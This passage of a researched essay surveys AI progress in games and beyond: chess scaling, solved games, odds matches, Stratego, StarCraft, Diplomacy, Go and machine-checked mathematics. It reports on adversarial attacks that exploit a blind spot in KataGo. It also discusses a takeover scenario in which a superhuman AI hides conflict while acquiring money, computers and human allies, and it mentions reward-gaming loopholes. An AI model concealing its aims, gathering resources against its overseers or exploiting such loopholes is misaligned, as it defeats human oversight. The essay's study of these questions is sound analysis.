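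The match gave a compute multiple of 32, so the CCRL figure is too high by a factor of two and the figure from self-testing by a factor of about 30. Because the rating gap is in the exponent, a modest error in it produces a very large error in the multiple. The difference probably arose because the gap was smaller in this experiment's very fast games than on CCRL, or because the matches of about 100 games were too short to measure it well. Diminishing returns do not explain it, since they would make the true multiple higher than the formula's result. It is safer to find the compute multiple directly, by giving the weaker engine more time until the match is even.

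Measured this way, software progress has not obviously slowed. Stockfish's efficiency doubled five times in the roughly eight years between versions 3 and 13, or once every 19 months. The Stockfish team says version 17 can analyze a game at least six times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality. That is 2.6 doublings in a little over three years, or about one every 15 months. Over the same three years, the gain on the Index at the longest time limit was only 75 points.

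The two doubling times come from different tests, so the small difference between them means little. But they suggest that the falling number of Elo points gained per year is a poor measure of how fast the software itself is improving. A newer engine can match an older one's play with far less compute and still gain few Elo points, because each doubling of compute adds so few points near the top.

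### Scaling laws in smaller games

Developers of real engines change software, hardware and training at the same time, which makes the effects of each hard to separate. Andy Jones avoided this problem in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* by training many AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Hex is simple enough to train programs of many sizes, and changing the size of the board varies the difficulty.

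On every size of Hex board Jones tested, the rating rose steadily with each doubling of training compute until it leveled off at perfect play. Larger boards needed more compute for the same performance, but the slope of the curve stayed the same. Jones could therefore calculate in advance how much compute was needed to reach a given strength on a given board size. Jones had not known whether the curve would contain sudden jumps and found none, but warned that this might be specific to Hex and its simple rules.

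Jones suggested a simple explanation for the slope. Perhaps each program in effect has a pool of strategies whose size is proportional to its compute, and the program with the best strategy wins. If one pool is twice as large as the other, the larger pool contains the best strategy two times out of three. A program with twice the compute would then win two thirds of its games against the other, a lead of about 120 Elo points.

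If each doubling of compute adds 120 Elo points, a program's odds of winning rise in proportion to its compute. At Stockfish 8's 24 points per doubling, doubling the odds takes five doublings, or 32 times the compute. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros reported a power law in Connect Four and Pentago, meaning that a program's odds against a fixed opponent grow as a fixed power of its compute. A chess engine whose gain per doubling keeps falling does not follow such a law on the ordinary Elo scale, although draws may explain part of the difference.

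Jones was surprised that extra search during a game could so easily replace training in Hex. Jones settled on the explanation that training has to prepare a program for every position it might meet, while search only has to deal with the one on the board.

Neumann and Gros found that the best use of a fixed compute budget is to train a larger network and stop long before it has finished improving, as researchers had already found for language models. They therefore thought that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero might have been stronger with larger networks.

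## How close programs are to perfect play, and what skill cannot overcome

Engines cannot keep getting stronger forever, because every finite game with fixed rules has a best possible standard of play. Chess is finite because the rules eventually end a game in which positions keep repeating, or in which nobody captures a piece or moves a pawn. Working backwards from the end of a game shows why a best standard exists. The rules make each finished position a win, a draw or a loss. One move earlier, the player to move can choose the best finished position within reach, so that position also has a definite value. Repeating this step gives a value to every position, including the starting one. A perfect player never makes a move that gives up any of this value, so no opponent can do better against that player than the starting position allows.

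Tic-tac-toe is small enough to work out by hand. Fewer than 6,000 positions can arise, and perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. A child who has learned the right replies will draw against any AI, so extra intelligence gives no advantage.

Poker has a ceiling too, although chance and hidden cards change what perfect play looks like. A player who always did the same thing with the same cards would be easy to read, so perfect play requires making some choices at random. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that two-player games of this kind have a strategy that cannot lose on average against any opponent, if the players take equal turns in each seat.

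### Solved games and how far people were from perfect

*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three levels of solving a game. In an ultra-weakly solved game, people know the result of perfect play but not how to achieve it. In Hex on a large board, for example, the first player can force a win, but nobody knows how. In a weakly solved game, people also know a strategy that secures the result from the starting position. In a strongly solved game, they know the result for every position that can arise.

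Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta weakly solved draughts and found that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Its programs worked backwards from the end of the game to calculate the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. They also searched forwards from the opening until each line of play reached one of those positions. Proving that a player can draw requires only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves, so the forward search covered only about 10¹⁴ of the game's 5 × 10²⁰ positions. The project began in 1989 and stopped in 1996 because the problem was still too hard. When it resumed in 2001, faster computers took one month to produce endgame tables that had first taken seven years.

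The best human draughts player was already close to this ceiling. Schaeffer and colleagues credit Marion Tinsley with three losses between 1950 and 1991, while ChessBase's *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers* counts seven losses in tens of thousands of games over 45 years. Tinsley cannot have made many mistakes that his opponents could exploit. Other mistakes went unnoticed for a long time. Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* describes a position that masters considered a certain win for White for 97 years, until the program Chinook proved them wrong in less than a second.

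Othello, in which players flip each other's discs, is also a draw with perfect play. In *Othello is Solved* (2023), Takizawa reduced the game to about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares and solved each with a modified version of an existing program. This required searching 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions. At the speed Takizawa reports, a single 3 GHz processor core would have needed about 1,300 years.

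Human experts had correctly predicted that perfect play in Othello ends in a draw, but their own play was much further from perfect than Tinsley's was in draughts. In 1997 the program Logistello beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0. Murakami must have made at least one losing mistake in every game, since perfect play would have secured him at least a draw.

| Game | Possible positions | Result of perfect play | Positions searched to prove it |
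|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | under 6,000 | Draw | Few enough to do by hand |
| Draughts (2007) | 5 × 10²⁰ | Draw | about 10¹⁴, plus endgame tables |
| Othello (2023) | about 10²⁸ | Draw | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Chess | 10⁴⁰ to 10⁵⁰ | Unproven, probably a draw | – |

Michael Bowling's group at the University of Alberta approximately solved heads-up limit hold'em in 2015. A perfect opponent who knew their program's entire strategy would win less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger compulsory bet) per hand on average. Someone who folded every hand would lose three quarters of a big blind per hand. A person could play the program for a lifetime and still be unable to tell from the results that it wasn't perfect. Nobody can calculate how much a perfect opponent would win against a human professional, because that would require the exact probability of every action the professional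 might take in every situation. But an earlier Alberta program beat a team of professionals in 2008, so they were further from perfect play than the 2015 program.

### Whether chess is close to being solved

As of late 2026, nobody has solved chess or even proved which result perfect play leads to. *The future of chess* (2023) calls this the remaining question now that programs outperform the world champion. In September 2026, Elon Musk claimed that chess will be fully solved (Dornbusch, 2026, *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »*).

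The solved games give a very rough idea of how much work a proof would take. In both draughts and Othello, the number of positions searched was about the total number of positions raised to the power of two thirds. If chess followed the same pattern, a proof would require searching between 10²⁶ and 10³⁴ positions. Even the lower figure is tens of millions of times the number searched for Othello. Takizawa names chess as a possible next target but thinks it might require theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

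Endgame tables give the correct result for every position with a certain number of pieces, but they are far from covering all of chess, which begins with 32 pieces. Lichess' *Op1* puts the number of legal positions at 4.2 × 10¹⁴ with seven pieces and 3.8 × 10¹⁶ with eight. Tables have covered all the seven-piece positions for years. In 2026 Lichess published tables for eight-piece positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. These are only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but about half of those that people reach in real games, and the tables fill 63 tebibytes (about 69 trillion bytes). Lichess describes a full set of eight-piece tables as "not on the horizon".

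### Felten's estimate of the distance to perfect play

Without a solution, people have to estimate the distance from an engine's rate of mistakes. Felten does this in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, from 2018. Here a mistake means a move that worsens the result the player could get against perfect play. If a player makes a mistake on a share e of moves, and a game lasts n moves for each side, then

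share of games without a mistake = (1 − e)ⁿ

If chess is a draw, the player draws its mistake-free games against a perfect opponent and at worst loses the others, so its score is at least ½ × (1 − e)ⁿ. If one color has a forced win instead, the player wins its mistake-free games with that color and loses with the other, so the minimum is the same when the colors alternate.

A player that makes mistakes on 1% of its moves, in games of 50 moves, plays 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, of its games without a mistake. It then scores at least 30%, which puts it at most 145 Elo points below perfect play. Felten used rounder numbers, with one mistake every two games and half of the games played perfectly, which gives a score of 25% and a gap of at most 200 points. The table applies the formula to other mistake rates.

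| Moves that are mistakes | Games without a mistake | Minimum score | Maximum gap to perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 48% | 17 |
| 0.5% | 78% | 39% | 78 |
| 1% | 60% | 30% | 145 |
| 2% | 36% | 18% | 261 |
| 5% | 8% | 4% | 559 |

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that their rate is known. But people usually estimate that rate by checking moves with another engine, which misses any mistake it would have made itself.

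It also assumes that the player makes mistakes no more often against a perfect opponent than against ordinary ones. This is the most doubtful assumption, because many drawn positions offer several moves that keep the draw, and some of those moves leave the opponent with only one correct reply. A perfect player who chose those moves could push the mistake rate far above 1%. Researchers did something similar in Go by training programs to lead KataGo into a type of position that it misjudged. Those programs beat it regularly, even though they were otherwise weak.

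Perfect players can have different ratings. One might choose at random among the moves that keep a draw, while another sets as many traps as possible. Neither would lose from a drawn position, but the second would score many more points against fallible opponents. The programs that solved draughts and Othello are weaker still at exploiting mistakes. They can always get at least a draw, but neither proof guarantees that they will win when an opponent blunders.

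### How the forecast of a ceiling at 3600 fared

Felten also cited computer scientist Kenneth Regan's estimate that perfect play would have a rating of about 3600. Regan uses an engine to measure how much players at each rating lose through their mistakes. The estimate comes from extending that relationship to a player who makes none.

Felten estimated Stockfish's rating at around 3400 and AlphaZero's at perhaps 3500, 100 points below perfect play. A player with that rating gap would score 36% against a perfect player. Under Felten's model, AlphaZero would therefore play 72% of its games without a mistake, or make about one mistake in every 150 moves. Ratings had been rising by about 50 points a year, so Felten expected them to level off within a few years.

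The estimate of 3600 now looks too low. On the Computer Chess Index's fixed computer, Stockfish gained 268 points at the longest time limit between February 2018 and January 2026. That gap implies an expected score of about 18% for the 2018 version against the 2026 version. If the 2018 version had been only 200 points below perfect play, it should have scored 24% even against a perfect opponent. Either Stockfish was further from perfect play in 2018 than Felten thought, or engines make more mistakes against stronger opponents than his model allows. Newer engines' ratings above 3600 are weaker evidence, because rating lists do not share a common zero.

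Felten's prediction that ratings would level off was partly right. He expected the slowdown too early and set the ceiling too low. Stockfish's largest single gain came in 2020, more than two years after his forecast. But he was right that ordinary games would soon leave little room for further gains. Since late 2021, Stockfish's rating in games from balanced openings has risen by only about 14 points a year.

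### Evidence from correspondence chess

With engines and several days for each move, correspondence chess players come closer to perfect play than anyone else. According to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Hans Berliner won the fifth correspondence world championship in the 1960s with twelve more wins than losses. Nickel (2025) reports in *Not all draws are the same* that draws now make up about 98% of games in many tournaments, too many for the usual tie-break rules to separate the players. Nickel has organized a tournament to test a tie-break that gives more credit for a draw to the player with more material.

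The share of draws is even higher at the very top. According to a contributor to the Lichess thread *ELO rating*, the 33rd world championship, which began in 2022, had 126 draws and no wins, and the 2024 Candidates tournament had 136 draws and one win. That win came from a blunder that was not among an engine's top five moves.

The run of 126 draws gives another estimate of the mistake rate. If more than about 2.4% of games at this level had a winner, a run that long would happen less than 5% of the time. If each side made 50 moves per game and opponents punished every mistake, this implies at most about one mistake in 4,000 moves. In Felten's model, a player who made mistakes at that rate would be within about four Elo points of perfect play.

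But opponents may not punish every mistake, because both players rely on much the same engines and may overlook the same winning chance. They also tend to choose solid openings, in which a player can make several inferior moves and still draw. The results therefore show that the best engines with days to think almost never lose a normal game to each other, but they do not rule out a stronger player who could win by steering the game into different kinds of positions.

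Engine matches from unbalanced openings show that engines still make mistakes. From any opening, two perfect players who each took White once would either draw both games or win one each. A score of 1½–½ therefore means that at least one engine made a mistake, and such scores occur regularly in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship. Engines seem nearly perfect from the normal starting position but not from positions close to the border between a win and a draw.

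### Endgame tables as a test

Endgame tables give a standard that does not depend on any engine's judgment. A correspondence master who commented on Felten's post suggested making engines play positions with seven or fewer pieces without the tables and counting how often they chose a wrong move, but lacked the hardware to try it. In the nearest available result, a contributor to *ELO rating* says that giving Stockfish the seven-piece tables now adds fewer than 5 Elo points, even in games from unbalanced openings. Stockfish therefore loses few points through mistakes in these endings. This is weaker evidence than the proposed test would provide, because many games are decided before so few pieces remain.

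People do much worse in such positions. Lichess used the new tables to check famous eight-piece endings played by some of the best players of their time. Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi drew a 1976 game from a position that White could have won, though the win is hard to find even with an engine. Peter Leko missed a win against Alexander Beliavsky in 2000. In the 1984 world championship match, Kasparov reached a position against Anatoly Karpov in which only one move would draw, and analysts needed about thirty years to show this convincingly.

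### Handicap stones in Go

Go players have long asked how many handicap stones they would need to beat a perfect player, sometimes called the God of Go. Before strong programs existed, professionals commonly guessed about three or four. In January 2018 the program Fine Art gave Ke Jie two stones and won. In one player's experience, KataGo on an ordinary home computer can now give the world's best players three or four stones and play an even game.

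If that is right, KataGo can already give professionals the handicap they expected to need against a perfect player, even though it still makes mistakes. A perfect player could presumably give more, so the old guesses were probably too low. The comparison is not exact, because KataGo can adapt its play to a weaker opponent and take risks that would fail against a perfect one. Even so, the best humans seem to be further from perfect play than professionals thought.

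Small advantages also matter more in Go than in chess. A chess player can lose a pawn and still draw, while a Go player needs only a fraction of a point to win and has many moves in which to gain it.

### How much material skill can overcome

In a chess handicap, called odds, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. The pseudonymous blogger titotal played Stockfish at odds to see how large an advantage an ordinary player would need to beat it, and described the results in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*. titotal estimated that a player rated about 1100 had a nominal one in 1.3 million chance of beating the engine in an even game.

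With Stockfish missing its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. With two bishops missing, each side won two games. With a rook missing, titotal lost about 20 games before getting a draw and played about 30 more before getting a win. With only a knight missing, titotal lost every time.

When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal tried to avoid blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible. With a queen counted as the usual nine points, titotal began with 39 points of material against Stockfish's 30, a 30% advantage. Exchanging all the knights and bishops would make it 27 against 18, a 50% advantage, and leave Stockfish with fewer pieces to set traps. An extra rook helps less because it starts in a corner and often enters the game late. By then, Stockfish had usually won back much of the difference.

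The same handicap is worth more to a better player. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who thinks an extra knight is worth about 1,000 Elo points to a strong master, 600 to a good club player and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who is likely to lose a piece by accident anyway.

Stockfish is not designed for odds games. Its search judges each move by the best reply it can find. When it is a queen down, it rates every move as losing, and little in its search favors the move that a person is most likely to answer badly. The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero have trained networks for odds games. Kaufman runs these versions of the engine on home computers and has tested them against players much stronger than titotal.

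In the table, "3+2" means the human had three minutes for the game plus two seconds per move. Leela usually took only a second or two per move, even in the longest games.

| Missing from Leela's side | Time limit | Opponent | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, standard network | 3+2 | David Navara (2024) | 25% of 6 games |
| Knight | 3+2 | Awonder Liang (2024) | 80% of 10 |
| Knight | 3+2 | Fabiano Caruana (2025) | 94% of 9 |
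| Knight | 3+2 | Hikaru Nakamura (2025) | 88% of 16 |
| Knight | 15+10 | Aleksandr Lenderman (2024) | 83% of 18 |
| Knight | 60+30 | Joel Benjamin (2025) | 44% of 8 |
| Rook | mostly 3+2 | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 (2025) | 75% of 59 |
| Rook | 90+30 | Players rated 1900 to 2463 (2025) | 71% of 31 |
| Queen, in return for a knight | 3+1 | Jeffery Xiong (2026) | 41% of 34 |
| Queen | 1+0 | Players with online ratings over 3000 (2024–25) | 81% of 446 |

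Training a network specifically for odds games made a large difference. Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Navara beat the standard network comfortably, but nine months later Liang won none of ten games at the same speed against the network trained for odds. The *'AI chess' directory* lists David Smerdon's 5–1 win over the engine Komodo at knight odds in 2020, before such networks existed. Engines have also become stronger in general since then, but the change between Navara's match and Liang's was too large and too quick for general improvement to explain most of it. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) also credits the specialized network for the result against Lenderman, 14 wins to 2.

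Time mattered as much as material. With three minutes plus two seconds per move (3+2), Nakamura won one game, drew two and lost 13. Other top-50 players had scored only 4% in 80 games, according to *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025). Yet Benjamin, rated 2473, about 300 points below those players, won his match at 60+30 with two wins, one loss and five draws. Kaufman reported that result, Caruana's and the one-minute games in posts in the thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). He thinks a match with Nakamura would be even at ten minutes plus five seconds per move.

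Games at rook odds, in which Leela starts without a rook, show how much extra time helps human players. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Kaufman calculates that Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in the fast games and 2321 in the slow ones. Having 90 minutes instead of three was therefore worth about 600 rating points to the humans. They still had to play very accurately to win, as nobody in Jerusalem won with an accuracy score below 97% on Lichess's measure, and some players lost with 90% to 92%.

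Kaufman estimates that at the longest time limits, a player needs a rating of about 2400 for an even match with an extra rook, and about 2600 with an extra knight. At blitz speed, even with an extra queen, a player needs to be nearly as strong as an International Master, the title below grandmaster. An ordinary player who beat Stockfish with an extra queen, as titotal did, would probably lose to the specialized version of Leela in fast games.

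Leela still cannot overcome some handicaps. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to come out ahead when Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Several grandmasters tried and failed before Xiong won 20–14. Kaufman expects Leela's results to drop noticeably with every minute added to the clock. A position without a queen is objectively lost, so Leela can save it only if the opponent makes mistakes, and people make fewer mistakes when they have more time.

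### What this suggests about a superhuman AI with few resources

titotal ran the experiment in response to an argument by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles compared humanity's position against a superhuman AI to that of an amateur playing a chess grandmaster: there is no point in working out the details, because the amateur cannot expect to win. titotal replied that an amateur can win with an extra queen. If people discovered a hostile AI early, it might be much more intelligent than they are but have far fewer resources, and might still depend on people for electricity and computers. In that case, a less capable AI that people could control might also be enough to defeat it.

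titotal concedes that chess cannot tell us how large the advantage would have to be. In the real world there are secrets, many more possible strategies, new technologies and allies who change sides, all of which favor the more intelligent side. Critics of the experiment also argue that chess is too small a game for the comparison. People may play noughts and crosses perfectly and chess fairly well, but in the world at large they may be closer to a child who has just learned the rules. If so, a modest lead in intelligence could outweigh a very large lead in resources. One commenter gives an example from strategy video games, where the built-in opponents often receive large material bonuses at the highest difficulty levels and good human players beat them anyway.

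A counterargument is that many real-world events are too chaotic for intelligence to help much. A brilliant forecaster cannot predict the weather on a given day next year much better than anyone else. Careful plans also need a margin for error, which resources provide. Results from chess don't show how much room real tasks leave for more skill.

Leela's results weaken titotal's numerical example, because a queen was a much smaller advantage against an engine trained to play without one. Estimates based on a system that was never trained for a situation can therefore badly understate what a system trained for it could do. But the results support titotal's general point, since people could still win with a large enough advantage and enough time to use it.

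The effect of time may be the more important one for AI. If software thinks and acts much faster than people, it could force them to respond at something like blitz speed. But a human organization can prepare its defenses in advance, while a chess player has to find each reply after the clock has started.

The analogy is weakest on early discovery, the point that matters most to titotal's argument. In odds chess, the human knows from the first move that there is an opponent, what it wants and which pieces it lacks. titotal's critics expect a superhuman AI to conceal any conflict until it is sure of winning. By then it might have acquired money, computers or human allies, whereas Leela has to play on without its queen. titotal's optimism depends on people noticing the AI while it is still weak, which odds matches don't test.

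## How far games resemble open-ended work

Chess and Go gave programs fixed rules, an exact simulator that needs little compute, a clear result, unlimited practice and an opponent of matching strength. Open-ended work, such as research or running a business, may offer none of these advantages. Some other games lack only one or two, so they help show which ones programs needed to become superhuman quickly.

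### What each advantage provides

A game's fixed rules give a program a complete list of the moves that it and its opponent can make. In business or war, an opponent can do something nobody had thought of. A search can't include such a move, so a plan that beats every known reply may still fail.

An exact simulator lets a program find out the consequences of a move without making it. Without one, the program has to predict them from what it has learned, and its errors build up with every step it looks ahead. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) gives social interaction as an example. An AI can simulate people only as well as it already understands them, so it needs outside data to discover where its simulation is wrong.

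Games have clear results, which the training procedure can use to identify better play. In Go, the program's score depends on winning, which is also what its designers want. For most work, somebody has to invent a score, and a program may find ways to raise it that nobody wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of examples from AI systems that learn from rewards, traces both these loopholes and the programs' most original strategies to the fact that training rewards whatever scores well, whether or not a person has ever done it.

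AlphaZero could practice without limit, and it played tens of millions of games of chess in its nine-hour training run. A company can't repeat a year to try a different strategy. If each attempt takes months, an AI has to learn much more from each one, or learn from records of what people did.

An opponent of similar strength keeps practice usefully difficult, because a program that always loses learns little. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a new network to beat KataGo. It would have lost almost every game against the full-strength engine, so they started it against early, weak versions and moved to stronger ones as its win rate rose. Self-play adjusts the difficulty automatically. In research, somebody has to find problems that are hard enough to teach something and easy enough to solve.

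### Hidden information in poker and Stratego

Poker has the same five advantages, but players can't see their opponents' cards. While the value of a chess move depends on the position it leads to, the value of a large bet in poker also depends on how the player would have acted with other cards, because opponents learn to fold against someone who bets heavily only with strong hands. A program therefore has to work out how often to take each action with every hand it might hold.

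The most successful poker methods reformulate the game around the information that everyone can see. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that this takes more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. The computation is manageable in Texas hold'em, where a player can hold only 1,326 different hands. Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four top professionals at the two-player, no-limit version in 2017, and its successor Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019. With more than two players, no strategy is guaranteed to avoid losing on average, so the evidence for Pluribus's strength comes entirely from its results.

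Each player in the board game Stratego secretly arranges 40 pieces. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, about 10³⁰ times the number of hold'em hands and far too many for the poker methods. DeepMind's DeepNash (*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) learned through self-play and chose its moves without search. DeepNash ranked third on the online platform Gravon and won nearly every match against other programs, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who worked on the project, expected it to do very well at a world championship. But Sokota and colleagues note that the best human players were still stronger, despite years of work by dozens of researchers and millions of dollars spent on computing.

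Sokota and colleagues built a program called Ataraxos that overtook them. One of its networks proposes moves and predicts the winner, and another, the belief network, estimates which pieces the opponent is hiding. To choose a move, Ataraxos

1. uses the belief network to generate likely arrangements of the hidden pieces,
2. plays out each candidate move against those arrangements,
3. estimates from the resulting positions how good each move is, and
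4. adjusts its move probabilities in the same way that training would, for this one decision.

Self-play can go in circles when information is hidden, because each new strategy beats the last one and then loses to an older one. Ataraxos avoids this by limiting how far its strategy can drift. Early in training it combines large updates with a strong pull toward stability, and later it reduces both.

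In 2025 the AI Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful player ever, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. This 85% score corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points. The games were spread over three weeks to give Niemeijer time to look for weaknesses, and Ataraxos did not adapt to him. At that year's world championship, it won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

Training Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars. A problem that a large industrial project had not solved became cheap to solve within three years, once a small team found a better method. This fits poorly with Christiano's view that large jumps come from a lack of investment, though few groups were working on Stratego. Ataraxos still relied on a simulator that the team had written for speed, which processed millions of moves per second. Sokota and colleagues expect the method to carry over to other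 decisions "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed", a condition that excludes most decisions in business and politics.

### Speed in real-time games

In real-time games, it can be hard to tell whether a program wins by making better decisions or by acting faster. The version of AlphaStar that beat the StarCraft professional MaNa in 2018 averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than many professionals. In battles, however, it acted in rapid bursts that no person could match with the same precision. It also saw everything visible on the map at once, while people have to move a camera. MaNa beat a later version that also had to move the camera, though that version had trained for only a week.

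For the 2019 tests, DeepMind gave AlphaStar a camera view and limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds. It then reached the top 0.15% of players in Europe but fell short of the very best. This weaker result suggests that speed and vision accounted for part of the earlier success, but how much is unclear because the 2019 version also had to play all three of the game's races.

AlphaStar needed more than ordinary self-play. After learning from human games, it trained against a league of other programs, some of which were trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones. Without varied opponents, a program can lose the ability to beat strategies it no longer faces.

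Dota 2 is played by two teams of five. In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a team of programs, beat the reigning world champions, OG, two games to none. It then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. OpenAI had trained it for ten months, giving it about 45,000 years of playing experience. The matches allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, which made the game much smaller than the one professionals play. The programs also received the game's state as numbers instead of reading it from a screen. OpenAI gave them a reaction time of about a fifth of a second, but critics still thought precise, perfectly coordinated reactions explained part of their success.

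Training a program for such games has since come to require much less computing power, at least for simple ones. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained in seven days on four graphics processors to play Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. The program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, leads of about 180 and 100 Elo points. It also ranked first every week during two months on the public ladder. The researchers' simulator can run more than 40 million frames of the game per second on a single processor, so the program could get almost unlimited practice with little hardware.

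### Negotiation in Diplomacy

Self-play doesn't provide suitable opponents for Diplomacy, a game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Between turns, the players talk in private, make promises and decide whether to keep them. A program that practices only with copies of itself can develop habits and signals that people don't share, so it may cooperate poorly with people even if it works very well with its copies.

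Meta's Cicero, a 2022 program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, learned from the messages in about 40,000 human games as well as from self-play. It chose its moves with a planning program that predicted what the other players would do, and used a language model to negotiate. In 40 anonymous online games against 82 people, it scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. These results do not establish that Cicero was better than the best human players. The games also used five-minute turns, which left little time for long negotiations.

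Hidden information and real-time play delayed superhuman programs, but researchers could still train them through practice in a simulator. In Diplomacy, the program's success depended on how people would respond to its messages, which no simulator could reproduce exactly. Much open-ended work has the same difficulty, since no set of rules determines how customers, colleagues and voters will respond.

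### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

Even with all five advantages, a program can make gross errors. Wang and colleagues trained a network solely to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Training the attacker took 14% as much compute as training KataGo, and the attacker won 97.3% of its games against a version of KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it stronger than any human.

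Amateurs easily beat the attacker at Go. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large group of stones in a loop around a smaller group, and then capturing the loop. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before it loses the stones, sometimes until the move before. One member of the team, a strong amateur, learned the method from the game records and won over 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo program online. He won even after giving it nine handicap stones.

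KataGo's creator, David Wu, gives a likely explanation in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group is safe if it surrounds two "eyes", empty points that the opponent can't fill. Players judge whether an eye is real by the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent controls two of them, the eye is usually false. This shortcut fails for some groups that form a loop. Such groups are rare in self-play, so the network seems to apply what it learned from ordinary groups. It needs a great many examples to learn the exception, which people can grasp after a few.

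More search helps KataGo, but not enough. Even when searching 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer, it lost 72% of its games against an attacker. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses by training new attackers against the improved programs.

| Program under attack | Defense | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
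|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Looped groups added to training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | More such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| Retrained KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program | A transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

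Each defense trained on examples of an attack worked well against that attack. KataGo learned to beat the original attacker almost every time after its developers started a small fraction of its training games from looped positions. But new attackers found variations that look trivial to people, such as a larger loop or a smaller group inside it. One found a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recovering.

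The transformer experiment tested whether the flaw came from the usual type of network, which processes the board in small local patches. A transformer can relate distant points directly, yet it lost to the same attack. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining both types loses to the attack significantly less often, but Tseng and colleagues note that it remains vulnerable. KataGo's move to transformers in 2026 is therefore unlikely to solve the problem by itself. Wu says extra examples have corrected the vast majority of the positions KataGo used to misjudge, but the underlying problem is "still unsolved".

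These results also show a limit of Elo ratings. A 97.3% score against KataGo would put the attacker about 620 points above it, although ordinary amateurs can beat the attacker. The rating formula assumes that a player who beats a strong opponent will also beat a weak one, and that assumption fails here. KataGo's rating reflects its average play against normal opponents, and that play kept improving for years while nobody noticed the flaw.

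A general AI could likewise be far better than people at most research and still make mistakes that a student would catch. Such mistakes do little harm if they're rare and nobody is looking for them, but they matter a great deal in security or finance, where people do look for them. The evidence about takeoff speed is more limited. Hidden flaws did not stop KataGo from getting stronger, so they are no reason to expect slow progress. People also might not find an AI's weaknesses in time. Players had used KataGo for about three years before anyone discovered this weakness, and finding it took a large computation and the freedom to experiment on a copy.

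### Mathematics, forecasting and freelance work

Language models now do many kinds of work outside games well enough to be compared with skilled people. Three cases differ in how easy the results are to check, where performance reaches its limit, and how much of the range of human skill AI has crossed.

| Work | How people check results | Ceiling | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with computer-checked proofs | A computer checks every step | None known | From unreliable arithmetic in 2020 to famous open problems in 2026 |
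| Forecasting | They wait for the event | Unavoidable chance | From far behind professionals in mid-2025 to about level in 2026 |
| Paid freelance projects | A person judges each one | A score of 100% | From 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026 |

#### Mathematics

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

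Proofs written in Lean share two of Go's advantages: the rules for a valid step are fixed, and the result is clear. An AI can try millions of steps and learn which ones lead to a proof without waiting for a person or an experiment. Unlike in Go, it has no equal opponent to provide suitable problems, but people have written down a huge number of problems of every difficulty, and an AI can invent more.

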